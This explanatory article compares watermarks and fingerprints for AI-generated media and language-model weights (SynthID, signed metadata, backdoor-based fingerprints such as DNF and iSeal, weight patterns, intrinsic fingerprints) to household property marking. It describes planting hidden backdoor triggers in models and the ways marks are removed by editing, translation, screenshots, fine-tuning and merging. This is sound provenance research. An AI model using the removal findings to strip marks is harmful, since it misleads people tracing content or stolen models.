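Google's method for marking pictures is closer to writing on a television, because it adds the mark after the image is finished. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks. An encoder slightly changes the picture's pixels, and a decoder later scores how likely a picture is to contain the mark.

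Engineers train the two networks together, starting with a large collection of images. The encoder marks each one, and software then alters both the marked and the unmarked versions as ordinary users might, for example by cropping or compressing them. The decoder has to tell which are which. Training adjusts both networks to reduce two kinds of error, missed marks and false alarms, while keeping each marked picture close to its original. In simplified notation, the aim is to choose an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* that minimise

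errors of *g* on altered *f*(*x*) + errors of *g* on altered *x*, with the difference between *x* and *f*(*x*) no greater than *ε*,

where *x* is the original picture and *ε* is the largest visible change that the engineers will accept. Nobody designs the pattern by hand. The encoder arrives at changes that the decoder can find and that people, if the training has worked, cannot see.

It is hard to measure automatically whether people can see an image watermark, so the DeepMind team tested this on themselves. They put original and marked pictures side by side and tried to pick out the marked one, aiming for a success rate close to the 50% that guessing would give. The test was demanding because they knew what their watermarks looked like and could zoom in. They showed outside raters one version at a time, which is closer to how people normally see pictures, and asked whether it had any visible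 flaws.

Black-and-white photographs, logos in a few flat colours and sparse drawings are as hard to mark as a line of code, because they have little texture to hide the changes in. A fainter mark on them is more fragile, and a stronger one may be visible. The designers can choose not to mark nearly uniform images.

A text detector and an image detector also set their thresholds differently. The key makes each score in unmarked text behave like a coin toss, so a statistician can calculate the false positive rate. A trained decoder comes with no such guarantee, so Gowal and colleagues measure its behaviour on pictures that they know to be unmarked. If *k* of *n* unmarked pictures score at least as high as the one under test, they calculate

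*p* = (1 + *k*) ÷ (*n* + 1).

If four of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one, *p* is 5 in 10,000. Flagging only pictures with a *p* of 0.001 or less keeps the false positive rate to at most 0.1%, as long as the unmarked pictures people submit resemble those in the test collection. A second calculation with marked pictures shows whether the score is unusually low for a marked one, and the detector can give no result when the evidence is unclear.

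Gowal and colleagues preferred a separate encoder to building the mark into the image generator, as Google did with text, because a separate encoder works with any generator, including ones that Google has not yet built. Its disadvantage is that it always alters the picture a little. They also point out that the encoder is much harder to replace than the decoder. Engineers can improve a decoder at any time, but pictures already in circulation keep their old marks, which detectors must still recognise. Police similarly have to recognise marks that householders put on their goods decades ago.

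Similarly, audio watermarks are embedded in the sound's frequency components, according to Google's own description, reported by Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. For video, Google marks the individual frames and treats the soundtrack separately. Its checking tool can therefore find a watermark in the sound between the tenth and twentieth seconds of a clip and none in the pictures, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining SynthID*. That could happen if somebody had added an AI-generated voice to ordinary footage. Claude does not generate audio or video, so Anthropic has no marks for either.

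### Signed metadata

Signed metadata leaves the picture or sound unchanged. A program calculates a short digest of the file's contents, then uses a private key to sign the digest together with a statement about the file's origin. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has since altered the contents, they no longer match the digest.

Checking a signature gives a yes-or-no answer, so the reader doesn't have to weigh probabilities or worry about whether the file is long enough. The public key is also safe to publish, because it can check signatures but can't create them. A text watermark like Claude's uses the same secret key to mark text and to check it, so a company that published the key to let people check texts would also let them mark texts.

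The note can also record that a picture came from a camera. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* describes phones that attach a note when they take a picture, which gives the photographer some evidence that the image is not AI-generated. SynthID can't provide this evidence, because a picture without its watermark may have come from a camera or from an AI system that doesn't use SynthID.

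Google uses both signed metadata and a watermark for much of its generated media because the metadata is easily lost, for instance when somebody takes a screenshot. Anthropic watermarks text but marks files only with signed metadata, so a picture from Claude that loses its metadata has no watermark in its pixels as a backup.

### What each mark encodes

A postcode on a laptop tells a police officer where to return it. AI watermarks are usually much less specific.

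| Mark | Where it sits | What a successful reading reveals |
|---|---|---|
| UV mark | On the surface of an item | An address |
| Forensic marking liquid | On the surface of an item | A glow shows that the liquid is there; the code leads to an owner through a register |
| Claude's text watermark | In the choice of words | Claude was probably involved |
| SynthID image watermark | In the pixels | A system that uses SynthID was probably involved; a separate code can say more |
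| Signed metadata | In a note inside the file | Who signed the note, and whatever it records |

Claude's text watermark has no code for the user, so running a detector on letters of complaint from two customers would not show which customer sent which letter. The signed note on Claude's files does not identify the user either.

SynthID-O, the version of SynthID's image watermark that Google offers to partners, can hide a code of 136 binary digits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Thirty-three digits would be enough to give everyone on Earth a separate number. Gowal and colleagues call this code the payload and describe using it to distinguish between models, users and the companies that share the system. An image watermark could therefore technically identify individual customers, and whether to use one that way is a decision about privacy.

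Much of that room is needed to guard against misreading, however. If the decoder read each of the 136 digits correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole code right in only about a quarter of pictures. Designers can repeat information so that a few wrong digits don't matter, but this leaves fewer digits for the message. Google also separates detecting a mark from reading its code. A damaged picture may still test positive after its code has become unreadable, much as a stolen computer may glow under an officer's lamp when too little of the liquid is left for a laboratory to identify.

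### Adoption by late 2026

Google's *SynthID Detector* reported in May 2025 that the company had marked more than 10 billion items. A year later Google counted over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. By October 2026 the number of marked images and videos had passed 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

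If the last two totals count the same things, Google and its partners were marking more than half a billion items a day between May and October. But the units are not entirely clear. The SynthID-Image paper refers to over ten billion "images and video frames", and a one-minute video at 24 frames a second has 1,440 frames. If some totals count frames and others count whole videos, the growth between them means little. The totals also don't measure the proportion of AI-generated media that carries a mark, because many systems don't use SynthID. People can run openly released models on their own computers, where it is hard to make them apply a watermark.

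Several other companies now put Google's watermark, SynthID, in their output. Google's public detector, which opened in October, recognises the mark in media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says Apple will join them soon. In May, Google also named ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as an adopter, but the company was not on the detector's list in October.

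Text watermarking has spread more recently. Google was already using SynthID-Text in Gemini in 2024, and Anthropic announced its own version in August 2026. In early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Opus 3 to the newest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or either of two other settings that control how the model chooses words. The watermark applies worldwide, both in Anthropic's own products and in text customers get through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

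This is far better coverage than any property-marking scheme achieved, and nobody had to visit people's homes to achieve it. Checking has not grown on the same scale. According to Rijo, Google reports about a million verification requests a day. Google's recent totals imply that this is roughly one request for every 570 newly marked items. Many of those requests will also be about pictures that never had a mark.

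## How model weights are marked and recognised

The watermark in Claude's or Gemini's text would not help anyone recognise a stolen copy of the model. Separate software applies the watermark key when it chooses each token, so a thief who ran the weights with ordinary software would get unmarked text. To recognise the copy, the owner needs a mark that is copied along with the weights.

An owner can train the model to give secret answers, write a pattern into the weights, or look for features that ordinary training left behind. Which method works depends mainly on access to the suspect model. If the thief sells it as an online service, the owner can send prompts and read the replies. If the thief publishes the files, or a court orders their disclosure, an examiner can inspect the weights directly.

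### Secret prompts and secret answers

The idea of a secret answer comes from a security flaw called a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes a model respond wrongly to particular inputs. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used backdoors to mark image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. The owner picks some secret pictures, gives each a wrong label and trains the classifier to repeat those labels while still labelling everything else correctly. To test a suspect model, the owner submits the secret pictures and counts how many of the wrong labels it gives.

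Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, fingerprinted language models in the same way, using prompts of 16 tokens and answers of one token. After a prompt such as "On a cold evening I like to eat", many models would produce "soup", so that answer would not identify any one of them. "Carburettor" would be distinctive, but training a model to produce it would distort the model more. As a compromise, Nasery and colleagues excluded the most likely tokens, which together had 80% of the probability, and chose an answer from just outside that group, which might be "porridge".

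They planted 24,576 such pairs in a version of Llama, Meta's openly released model, with little loss of performance. An owner might want that many because whoever runs the suspect model sees the prompts used in each test and can block them afterwards. At four pairs a test, 24,576 pairs would be enough for 6,144 tests.

An owner can also plant a rule in a model and write new prompts from it as needed. *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to give a fixed reply, "I AM A LIVE", when a prompt contains two cues. One is a style, such as Shakespearean English or computer code, and the other is a small detail within it, such as a variable with a particular odd name. The training included prompts with both cues, only one or neither, so that the models would answer normally unless both were present. All three marked models gave the fixed reply reliably when both cues were present,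 and unrelated models never did.

Ordinary prompts triggered the reply three times in 10,000. Xu and colleagues call this a false positive rate, but it seems to describe how the marked model behaves. If so, it measures how often a legitimate user would get a baffling answer and has little to do with how often the owner would accuse the wrong company.

Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, designed a planted fingerprint for lawsuits, in which the accused company controls the suspect model and a judge can only send it prompts. It works as follows:

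1. A registration authority draws a secret key of 32 hexadecimal digits and uses it to set up an encoder, a neural network that scrambles text.
2. The owner fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, until it can recover the original text from the scrambled version.
3. In a dispute, the judge scrambles a text that the authority has kept, sends it to the suspect and measures how closely the reply resembles the original.

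A model without this training should not be able to unscramble the text. The judge doesn't need an exact match, because an error-correcting code allows for some changes to the reply. Xiong and colleagues marked 12 language models, and all of them passed the test. As with forensic marking liquid, an investigator can't use the mark without the records that a third party keeps.

A model can also be marked without scrambled prompts and fixed replies. For *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 300 short texts about two invented families and trained models on them. Their test gives a model the first half of a text and compares its continuation with the real second half. The score is the chance that a family text gets a closer continuation than a text from outside the collection. Marked models scored 100% and an unmarked one scored 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

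### The chance of a false match

Suppose that an unrelated model would give the secret answer to any one prompt with a probability of 1 in 100. If the owner tries four prompts and the answers are independent, the probability of four matches is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,000.

If an unmarked model had a 1 in 100 chance of giving each planted answer, the probability of three or more matches out of four would be about 1 in 250,000. The 1 in 100 figure is realistic, because the unmarked model in Nasery and colleagues' experiments gave the planted answers an average probability of 0.014. At that rate, the probability of four matches is about 1 in 26 million.

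The owner also has to count the prompts that didn't match. At this rate, an unrelated model would match about 100 prompts out of 10,000, so four matches picked from a long list of failures are worthless as evidence. Testing many suspect models also raises the risk of a false match, but by less. Across 1,000 unrelated models, the chance that at least one would match all four prompts is about 1 in 100,000.

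Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if a match on one prompt doesn't make a match on the next more likely. Suppose one unrelated model in 1,000 always gives the secret answers, perhaps because its developers unknowingly trained it on a web page that listed them. The other 999 give each answer 0.9% of the time. The average for a single prompt is still about 1 in 100, but the chance that a randomly chosen unrelated model matches all four is about 1 in 1,000, which is 100,000 times higher than the 1 in 100 million obtained by multiplying.

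DNF's prompts all produce the same reply, so four matches are closer to one secret tested four times than to four separate secrets. Prompts with unconnected answers are better. Nasery and colleagues go further and draw each answer at random from three candidates. As long as the draws stay secret, no unrelated model can be right more than a third of the time on average, and a correct answer to one prompt does not help with the next. This limit is much weaker than 1 in 100, but it requires no assumptions about how unrelated models behave. An owner who relied on it alone would need 17 matches out of 17 to bring the chance of a false match below 1 in 100 million.

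Otherwise, the owner has to estimate the figure of 1 in 100 by trying the prompts on models known to be unrelated, and the estimate depends on which models the owner chooses. Adi and colleagues assumed that a classifier would label a picture that fits no category at random, so with ten labels it would match one time in ten. But two classifiers trained on similar photographs might both label a brown smudge as a dog. A language model trained mostly on British writing may also output "porridge" more often than the American models used for comparison. If the true probability of a match is 1 in 10 for models like the suspect, four matches have a probability of 1 in 10,000, even if the estimate from the comparison models was 1 in 100 million.

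iSeal's key has 16³² possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which Xiong and colleagues cite to show that two owners will almost certainly never receive the same key. The chance that an unrelated model passes the test depends instead on how well such models can reproduce scrambled text and how close a resemblance the judge requires.

### Patterns in the weights

A year before Adi and colleagues published their method, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues put a mark into the weights themselves (*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). Their mark is a string of binary digits, and the key is a table of random numbers with one row for each digit. To read a digit, the examiner multiplies each weight by the corresponding number in that digit's row and adds up the results. The digit is 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

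Suppose a layer has three weights, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, and the row for the first digit is 1, −1 and −2. Multiplying each weight by the matching number in the row and adding the results gives 0.3 + 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.5, so the digit is 0. To get a 1, the owner could lower the third weight to 0.2, which would raise the total to 0.1. In a real layer with hundreds of weights, many tiny changes can have the same effect.

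Uchida and colleagues found that altering a finished model directly made it perform worse, so they put the mark in during training. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of the model's mistakes. They added a second term:

total = error on the task + *λ* × error in the mark,

where *λ* sets how much the mark counts. They used 0.01. A large network has many settings of its weights that work about equally well, and the extra term steers training towards one that contains the mark. With 256 digits hidden in one layer, an image classifier mislabelled 7.97% of test pictures, compared with 8.04% for one without a mark.

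In an unmarked model, each digit should match about half the time. If the digits are independent, all 32 would match by luck about once in 4.3 billion tries, provided the owner fixed the key and the digits in advance. This test requires the suspect's weight files, so it would not work on a model that the thief offers only as an online service. *SEAL* (2025) describes a newer scheme for language models, in which an examiner can read the mark either from the files or through prompts. After deliberate attempts to disturb a 256-digit mark, the researchers read it through prompts and got at most 4.1% of the digits wrong, or about 10. An unmarked model would give about 128 wrong digits.

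### Telling one recipient's copy from another's

A developer that licenses a model to several companies may want to know whose copy leaked. *ZK-Trace* (2026) distinguishes proving ownership from identifying a recipient, which requires a separate identifier in each copy. Uchida and colleagues had already suggested fine-tuning an individual mark into each copy before the owner hands it over. A 256-digit mark is easily long enough to give each copy a different identifier.

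The owner can give each licensee's copy its own set of secret prompts. The test then takes longer, because the owner has to try every licensee's prompts on the suspect model. With 500 licensees and four prompts each, that is 2,000 queries. There are also 500 opportunities for a false match, so the probability of one rises from the 1 in 100 million calculated earlier to about 1 in 200,000. This is still small, but a false match would lead the owner to blame a particular customer wrongly.

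Fine-tuning a model separately for every customer is expensive. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to produce the weight changes for a fingerprint from a written description, such as a trigger phrase and the customer ID that the model should give in reply. Each new description takes one pass through the generator and no further training of the model. However, they count a fingerprint as successful if the reply is significantly closer to the intended one than chance would explain. A customer ID that is nearly right could meet that standard and still belong to another customer.

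According to *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026), recipients who combine their copies can produce a model whose mark does not reliably match any of theirs. Some schemes therefore use codes that should still point to at least one of those recipients. *LineageMark* (2026) addresses a related problem, where several developers improve an open model in turn and each wants a mark in the weights to record their contribution.

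### Intrinsic fingerprints

An intrinsic fingerprint is already present in a model's weights, so an owner can use it even if somebody took a copy before the owner planted a fingerprint. Developers usually start a new model from random weights, and two models trained separately end up with very different weights. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and often stays close to them.

*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, sorts methods of recognising a model by whether they compare weights, internal activity or replies. An examiner needs the model's files to compare weights, and usually to compare internal activity, but can compare replies by sending prompts. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reduces part of each layer to a single number, based on how strongly its weights stretch an input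 in different directions. The list of these numbers is the fingerprint, and an examiner can calculate it without running the model.

TrFP, a method that Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compares internal activity. When a language model processes a sentence, each layer receives a long list of numbers, changes it and passes it on. TrFP runs the same 200 pieces of text through both models and records three things at every layer:

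- the size of the layer's change, relative to the size of the list it received;
- the difference between that figure and the previous layer's;
- how far the list has moved from its starting point.

The list can be pictured as an arrow. Suppose it starts with a length of 10, the first layer lengthens it by 2, and the second layer makes a change of size 3. The relative changes are 2/10 = 0.2 and 3/12 = 0.25, a difference of 0.05. The arrow's tip ends up 5 from where it started if the second change points the same way as the first, and 1 if it points straight back. None of these measurements depends on the order in which a model stores its numbers, so they can be compared across models that store them in different orders.

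TrFP puts the measurements on a common scale, then calculates a similarity score and treats 0.5 or more as a sign of common origin. Tang and colleagues tested it on 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned versions and merged ones, which combine the weights of two or more models. TrFP correctly classified all 98 related pairs, which had an average score of 0.887, and all 672 unrelated pairs, which averaged 0.248.

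The result is less conclusive than it appears from the 672 correct answers. If the unrelated pairs were independent, a run without errors would make a false positive rate above about 0.4% unlikely. But seven model families can be paired in only 21 ways, and three of the seven are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. With 21 independent comparisons, a rate as high as 13% would remain plausible. The true upper limit is probably somewhere between 0.4% and 13%.

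### Similarity between unrelated models

Two models can be very similar without sharing an origin. REEF, an earlier method, compares the internal activity of two models and treats a score below 0.5 as a sign that they are unrelated. Tang and colleagues found that this kind of score can be badly inflated. Two sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers, scored 0.976. A standard correction reduced the score to 0.001.

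The correction did not solve the problem for real models, as seven with no shared ancestry still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 when compared with one another. When the researchers replaced the models' weights with random ones, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from training. Developers train on much the same kinds of text, and their models may learn to represent it in similar ways.

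In the test with 56 models, REEF recognised every related pair and also flagged every unrelated one. A higher threshold would have helped, but only up to a point. One small Qwen model scored 0.685 with a separately trained Qwen model and 0.674 with its own fine-tuned version. (Both came from the same company, so they may have had training data in common.)

In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) include the comparison in the test itself. They collect the suspect's replies and calculate how probable each word is according to the owner's model and three unrelated reference models. The suspect gets a high score only if it is closer to the owner's model than to the others. The test needs only prompts, but it is often less reliable than inspecting the files. With the false positive rate set at 3%, the true positive rate ranged from 54% for a Llama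 model to 100% for a Qwen model. At that setting, an owner who screened 1,000 unrelated models would wrongly flag about 30. A high score may be enough to choose which models to investigate further, but it is far weaker evidence than four matching secret answers.

### Serial numbers, ink and scratches

These methods correspond roughly to familiar ways of recognising a stolen television.

| Method | Household counterpart | What goes in | What the test measures | Access needed | Can it identify the recipient? |
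|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret prompts and answers | UV ink | Training on secret pairs or a secret rule | How many secret answers come back | Prompts and replies | Only if each copy has its own secrets |
| Pattern in the weights | UV ink | Digits placed with a secret key | How many digits match | Usually the weight files | Only if each copy has its own digits |
| Recipient-specific mark | Serial number | A different secret or pattern in each copy | Whose mark matches | Depends on the kind of mark | Yes |
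| Intrinsic fingerprint | Scratches | Nothing | Similarity to the owner's model, compared with unrelated models | Usually the files; sometimes prompts and replies | No |

The comparison with scratches is the loosest. Scratches distinguish a television from others of the same make because it gets them in use, whereas a model has its intrinsic fingerprint before anyone copies it, so all the copies share it. In that respect the fingerprint is more like a flaw in a mould, which appears on every casting and identifies the factory but not the buyer. Anyone with a copy of the model can measure the fingerprint, so measuring it does not by itself show who made the original.

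### Copying behaviour without the weights

A thief can also copy much of what a model does without taking its weights. Distillation means training a new model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The thief sends the teacher thousands of questions through its public service and trains the student on the answers. The student has its own weights, so a pattern in the teacher's weights does not pass to it, just as a copy of a chair lacks the UV ink on the original. The teacher's secret answers do not pass to it either, unless the thief happens to ask for them.

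A text watermark is different because it is in the answers themselves. It makes certain tokens more likely to follow certain others, and a student model trained on enough marked text may learn some of the same patterns. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They had one Llama model write 100,000 instructions and answers, then fine-tuned another on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. They could still detect the effect when only 5% of the training text was marked, and the probability of so strong a result by chance was less than 1 in 100,000.

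The ordinary watermark detector finds very little in the student's writing, because the student learns the preference only for tokens that follow runs it saw in training, and most of what it writes contains other runs. Sander and colleagues therefore fed marked text from the teacher into the student and checked which token the student predicted at each point. They counted each run only once, because repeats are not independent evidence. This test requires the student's weights. When they could only prompt the student, they had to collect its writing and score only the runs that were likely to have been in its training data, which gave a much weaker signal.

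Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, improved the test that uses prompts alone. They take a small unmarked model and calculate how its weights would shift if it learned from the suspect's replies. They do the same for text that the teacher writes with the true key and with each of 999 decoy keys. Most of these shifts look alike because the texts deal with similar problems, so the researchers subtract what ordinary models have in common. If the suspect learned from the teacher, what remains of the shift from its replies should be closest to what remains of the shift from the true-key text.

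The probability of getting the result by chance comes from the same ranking formula that Google uses for SynthID images, with decoy keys in place of unmarked pictures. If the true key scores higher than all 999 decoys, the probability is 0.001. The decoys serve the same purpose as unrelated models in a fingerprint test, but the owner doesn't need to check that they are representative, because the same random process produces them and the true key. The number of decoys limits the strength of the evidence. To reach a probability of 1 in 100 million, the owner would need almost 100 million decoys and a set of teacher texts for each.

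Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models of 24 types on marked solutions to mathematics problems. When the watermark depended on one preceding token, they detected 79% of the students at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 29% for the 2024 method. With three preceding tokens, they detected 45%, compared with 1.3% for the 2024 method. Google's published experiments with SynthID-Text used four preceding tokens, so students of a model marked that way may be even harder to detect.

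The test also depends on using prompts about the right subject. The table shows how many of 100 students the researchers detected with different kinds of prompts, at a false positive rate of 1% and with three preceding tokens. All the students had learned from the same collection of mathematics problems.

| Prompts used in the test | Students detected |
|---|---|
| New problems from the same collection | 83% |
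| MATH, another set of mathematics problems | 38% |
| GSM8K, school-level word problems | 10% |
| Computer code | 4% |
| General conversation | 1% |

The last figure is what chance would produce. An owner who tests a suspect model on the wrong subject will find nothing, even if the thief copied the model extensively. Detection was also no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text was marked, and it passed 90% only when three-quarters was marked. Sander and colleagues detected copying with 5% marked text, but they had access to the student model's weights.

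A trace can pass to a student model even if the student is never trained on the teacher model's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), researchers trained students using only the scores a teacher gave their answers. The students still developed recognisable patterns in how they set out answers and solved problems.

Owners can use the same effect to mark their own models. A model trained on watermarked text learns to produce the watermark unaided, and so do copies made from its weights. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) limits the watermark to one kind of text, such as French. An owner who suspects that another model is a copy can then send it any questions in French and look for the watermark in the replies.

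Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, found that this damages the model's French more than earlier tests had suggested. Accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 64% to 61%, but an AI judge's average grade for the model's responses to 500 French creative-writing prompts fell from 7.76 to 3.73. Multiple-choice questions had not revealed the damage because they require little writing.

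Hwang and colleagues argue that the mark was stronger than it needed to be. A text watermark has to be detectable in a single document, whereas the owner of a model can combine many replies. An excess of favoured tokens of only half a standard deviation is useless in one reply, but 100 such replies of the same length together give an excess of five standard deviations. They therefore favour a token only when it is nearly as likely as the model's first choice. "Grey" might get a boost where "overcast" was slightly ahead, but an implausible word would not. This gave better French for the same strength of evidence.

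## How marks wear off or are removed

A mark may fade by accident, as when sunlight degrades a UV mark. Routine processing may also remove it unintentionally, such as when somebody cleans a television, edits an essay or adapts a model. Or somebody may remove it on purpose. Most researchers test marks against routine changes, but good results on those tests do not show how well a mark would withstand deliberate removal.

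### Sunlight, surfaces and short passages

UV ink in direct sunlight disappears after a few months, according to the Crime Prevention Website. British police knew this when they gave away UV pens in the 1980s, and they asked people to mark the undersides of their belongings. Preservation Equipment's product page, *UV Security Marker Pen*, lists a life of up to two years in normal daylight. Both figures may be right, since a shelf indoors gets far less UV light than a garden. Avon and Somerset Police advise owners in *Mark your prized possessions* to refresh the mark regularly. With a two-year ink, someone who keeps a television for eight years would have to write the same code four times, and organisers have found it hard to get people to mark their belongings even once.

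How long a mark lasts also depends on the surface. *Trodat Security Marker* (Fillmore, 1995) tested an Austrian rubber stamp that prints in UV ink. The manufacturer claimed that it would leave a permanent mark on most surfaces, including metal.

| Surface | How well the mark held |
|---|---|
| Hard plastic, paper, and objects coated with plastic, vinyl or lacquer | Permanently |
| Leather, synthetic clothing and some unpolished bare metals | Less well |
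| Highly polished bare metal | Poorly |

The stamp therefore suited the casing of a television but not a silver dish. It was also too big for small objects, including most jewellery, whatever the metal. Fillmore tested whether the ink adhered, so "permanently" does not mean the mark would still glow after a year on a sunny windowsill.

A handwritten code takes up less room than a stamped one, but the Crime Prevention Website says postcodes are still unsuitable for very small items and many antiques. A written code also has to stay legible. If the house number, 50, wears off the code XY52RS50, the remaining postcode narrows the search only to about twenty houses. Forensic marking liquids fit on almost anything, and Secured by Design's *Property marking*, a British police-backed guide, says the smallest trace is often enough to identify the owner.

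Digital marks do not fade. An exact copy of a file contains the full mark, and model weights stored for ten years would give the same test result as on the first day. The closest digital equivalent of an unsuitable surface is a text with too little room for the mark. Anthropic warns that a very short passage may not give a reliable signal, and this also affects quotations from longer texts.

The mark may also be weak from the start in six older Claude models if a developer changes the temperature, top_k or top_p. Top_k limits the model to the *k* most likely tokens, and top_p limits it to the smallest group of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches *p*. A likely reason is that some values leave few tokens for the key to select from. If "grey" has a probability of 50% and "overcast" 30%, a top_p of 0.5 leaves only "grey".

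### Cleaning, editing and screenshots

There is little evidence on how well UV ink withstands cleaning. The seller ESPO describes its pen as waterproof on most surfaces (*Property Marking UV Pen*), but many household cleaners are harsher than water.

Claude's watermark survives copying and pasting, and Anthropic expects it to survive some editing. Heavy editing, paraphrase, translation or mixing with other writing may destroy it. In the published SynthID-Text experiments, each seed depended on the previous four tokens, so the detector can recover a token's true score only if that token and the four before it are unchanged. A single new token can therefore spoil its own score and the scores of the next four tokens.

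Suppose an editor changes a share *p* of the words, scattered at random through the text. The share of scores that remain usable is

(1 − *p*)⁵.

If the editor changes 10% of the words, about 59% of the scores remain (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The table shows the effect on the earlier one-round example, at a false positive rate of about 1%.

| Words changed | Scores still usable | 200-word texts caught | 800-word texts caught |
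|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | About 89% | More than 99.99% |
| 5% | 77% | About 66% | About 99.9% |
| 10% | 59% | About 40% | About 97% |
| 20% | 33% | About 12% | About 50% |
| 50% | 3% | About 1% | About 2% |

Detectors that use more rounds should tolerate more editing than this. The position of the changes also matters. Rewriting one block of 160 words in an 800-word article also changes 20% of the text, but it spoils only about 164 scores, and the detector would still catch the article more than 99.9% of the time. A human translator replaces every word, which leaves no scores.

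Engineers can train an image watermark to withstand the changes they expect. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs, applying 30 kinds of ordinary change to each, including rotation, compression, added noise and altered colours. In one version they picked the strength of each change at random from a set range, and in another they used the most severe strength. They set each detector's threshold to give an average false positive rate of 0.1% on severely altered pictures. SynthID-O performed best overall, followed by a method called WAM.

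| Changes | SynthID-O, true positive rate | WAM, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All kinds, most severe strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several changes combined, most severe strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

The test used 30 versions of each of 10,000 pictures, so the middle row works out to about 840 misses out of 300,000 for SynthID-O and about 50,000 for WAM. Another rival, StegaStamp, did very well against noise but caught only about 15% of pictures after the most severe spatial changes, such as rotation.

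Google DeepMind made SynthID-O, ran the test and chose the changes, so an independent test might find a smaller gap. The researchers used photographs because they considered photographs the most likely source of misinformation. Logos and sparse drawings are harder to mark and might do worse. The hidden code was easier to damage than the mark itself. After the most severe combined changes, the decoder read 89.5% of the digits in SynthID-O's code correctly, getting about 14 of the 136 wrong.

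Signed metadata can disappear without changing how a picture looks, and without anyone trying to hide where the file came from. A screenshot saves the colours on the screen as a new file, which keeps a watermark in the pixels but not the signed metadata from the old file. Rijo notes that some platforms also strip metadata from uploaded files, and Anthropic lists re-saving and conversion to another format as further causes. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, makes the same point about text, which loses all its file metadata when somebody pastes it into a plain text editor.

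### Fine-tuning and merging

People who copy a model usually want to adapt it to their own purposes. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies fine-tuning as one of the most common changes and the main test of a fingerprint's durability. Other changes include storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation), removing less important weights (pruning) and combining the model with others (merging).

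The table shows how three planted fingerprints fared in their designers' own tests.

| Fingerprint | What the percentage measures | After fine-tuning | After merging with an unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| iSeal | Tests passed | 100% on four models | Not tested |
| DNF, computer-code version | Prompts that produced the secret reply | 34% and 98% on one model, with different training data | Slightly below Instructional Fingerprinting, a rival method |
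| DNF, Shakespearean version | Prompts that produced the secret reply | 62–91% across three models | 87–100% when each model contributed half; 0–100% when the marked model contributed 30% |
| KinGuard | How well the model's scores separate secret texts from others; 50% is guessing | 62–100% across three models | Close to 100% on one model |

These percentages are not comparable, and DNF's 34% is much stronger evidence than KinGuard's 62%. With DNF, an owner who tried ten prompts at random would have about a 98% chance of getting the secret reply at least once, and unrelated models never gave it. On KinGuard's test, an unmarked model scored 55%. If Xu and colleagues compared about 300 texts of each kind, chance would typically move each score by two or three points.

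Merging weakens a fingerprint by averaging it with weights that lack it. Suppose a fingerprint raises the secret reply's score inside the model by ten points, and the reply needs four extra points to beat the model's ordinary answer. In a simple weighted average, a marked model with a 50% share adds five points, so the merged model still gives the secret reply. With a 30% share it adds only three, and the merged model gives its ordinary answer. This could explain why the fingerprint tends to vanish suddenly. In Xu and colleagues' tests of DNF on a Mistral model, the success rate was 97% when the marked model's share was 50%, 66% at 40% and zero at 30%. With a different merging method, which drops small changes to the weights before combining the rest, the success rate at 30% was 59%.

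*FPEdit* (2025) reports the same general decline as the unmarked model's share grows, except for a method called UTF, which stayed at 100% at every ratio tested. This is probably because UTF uses tokens that rarely appear in training data, so the unmarked model has learned little about them that could weaken the fingerprint.

Instructional Fingerprinting, from *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), trains a model to give a fixed reply to improbable instructions. The DNF and KinGuard papers report opposite results for this method, though they have the same first author and overlapping teams. The iSeal paper also tests it.

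| Tests reported in | How the fingerprint was planted | Model | Later fine-tuning | Fingerprint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSeal | Through an adapter, a small set of extra weights | Llama 2 and three others | 52,000 examples | 100% |
| DNF | Ordinary fine-tuning, with prompts laid out as dialogue | Mistral | 5,000 examples from either of two collections | 100% |
| KinGuard | Ordinary fine-tuning | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 6,000, 15,000 or 52,000 examples | 0% |
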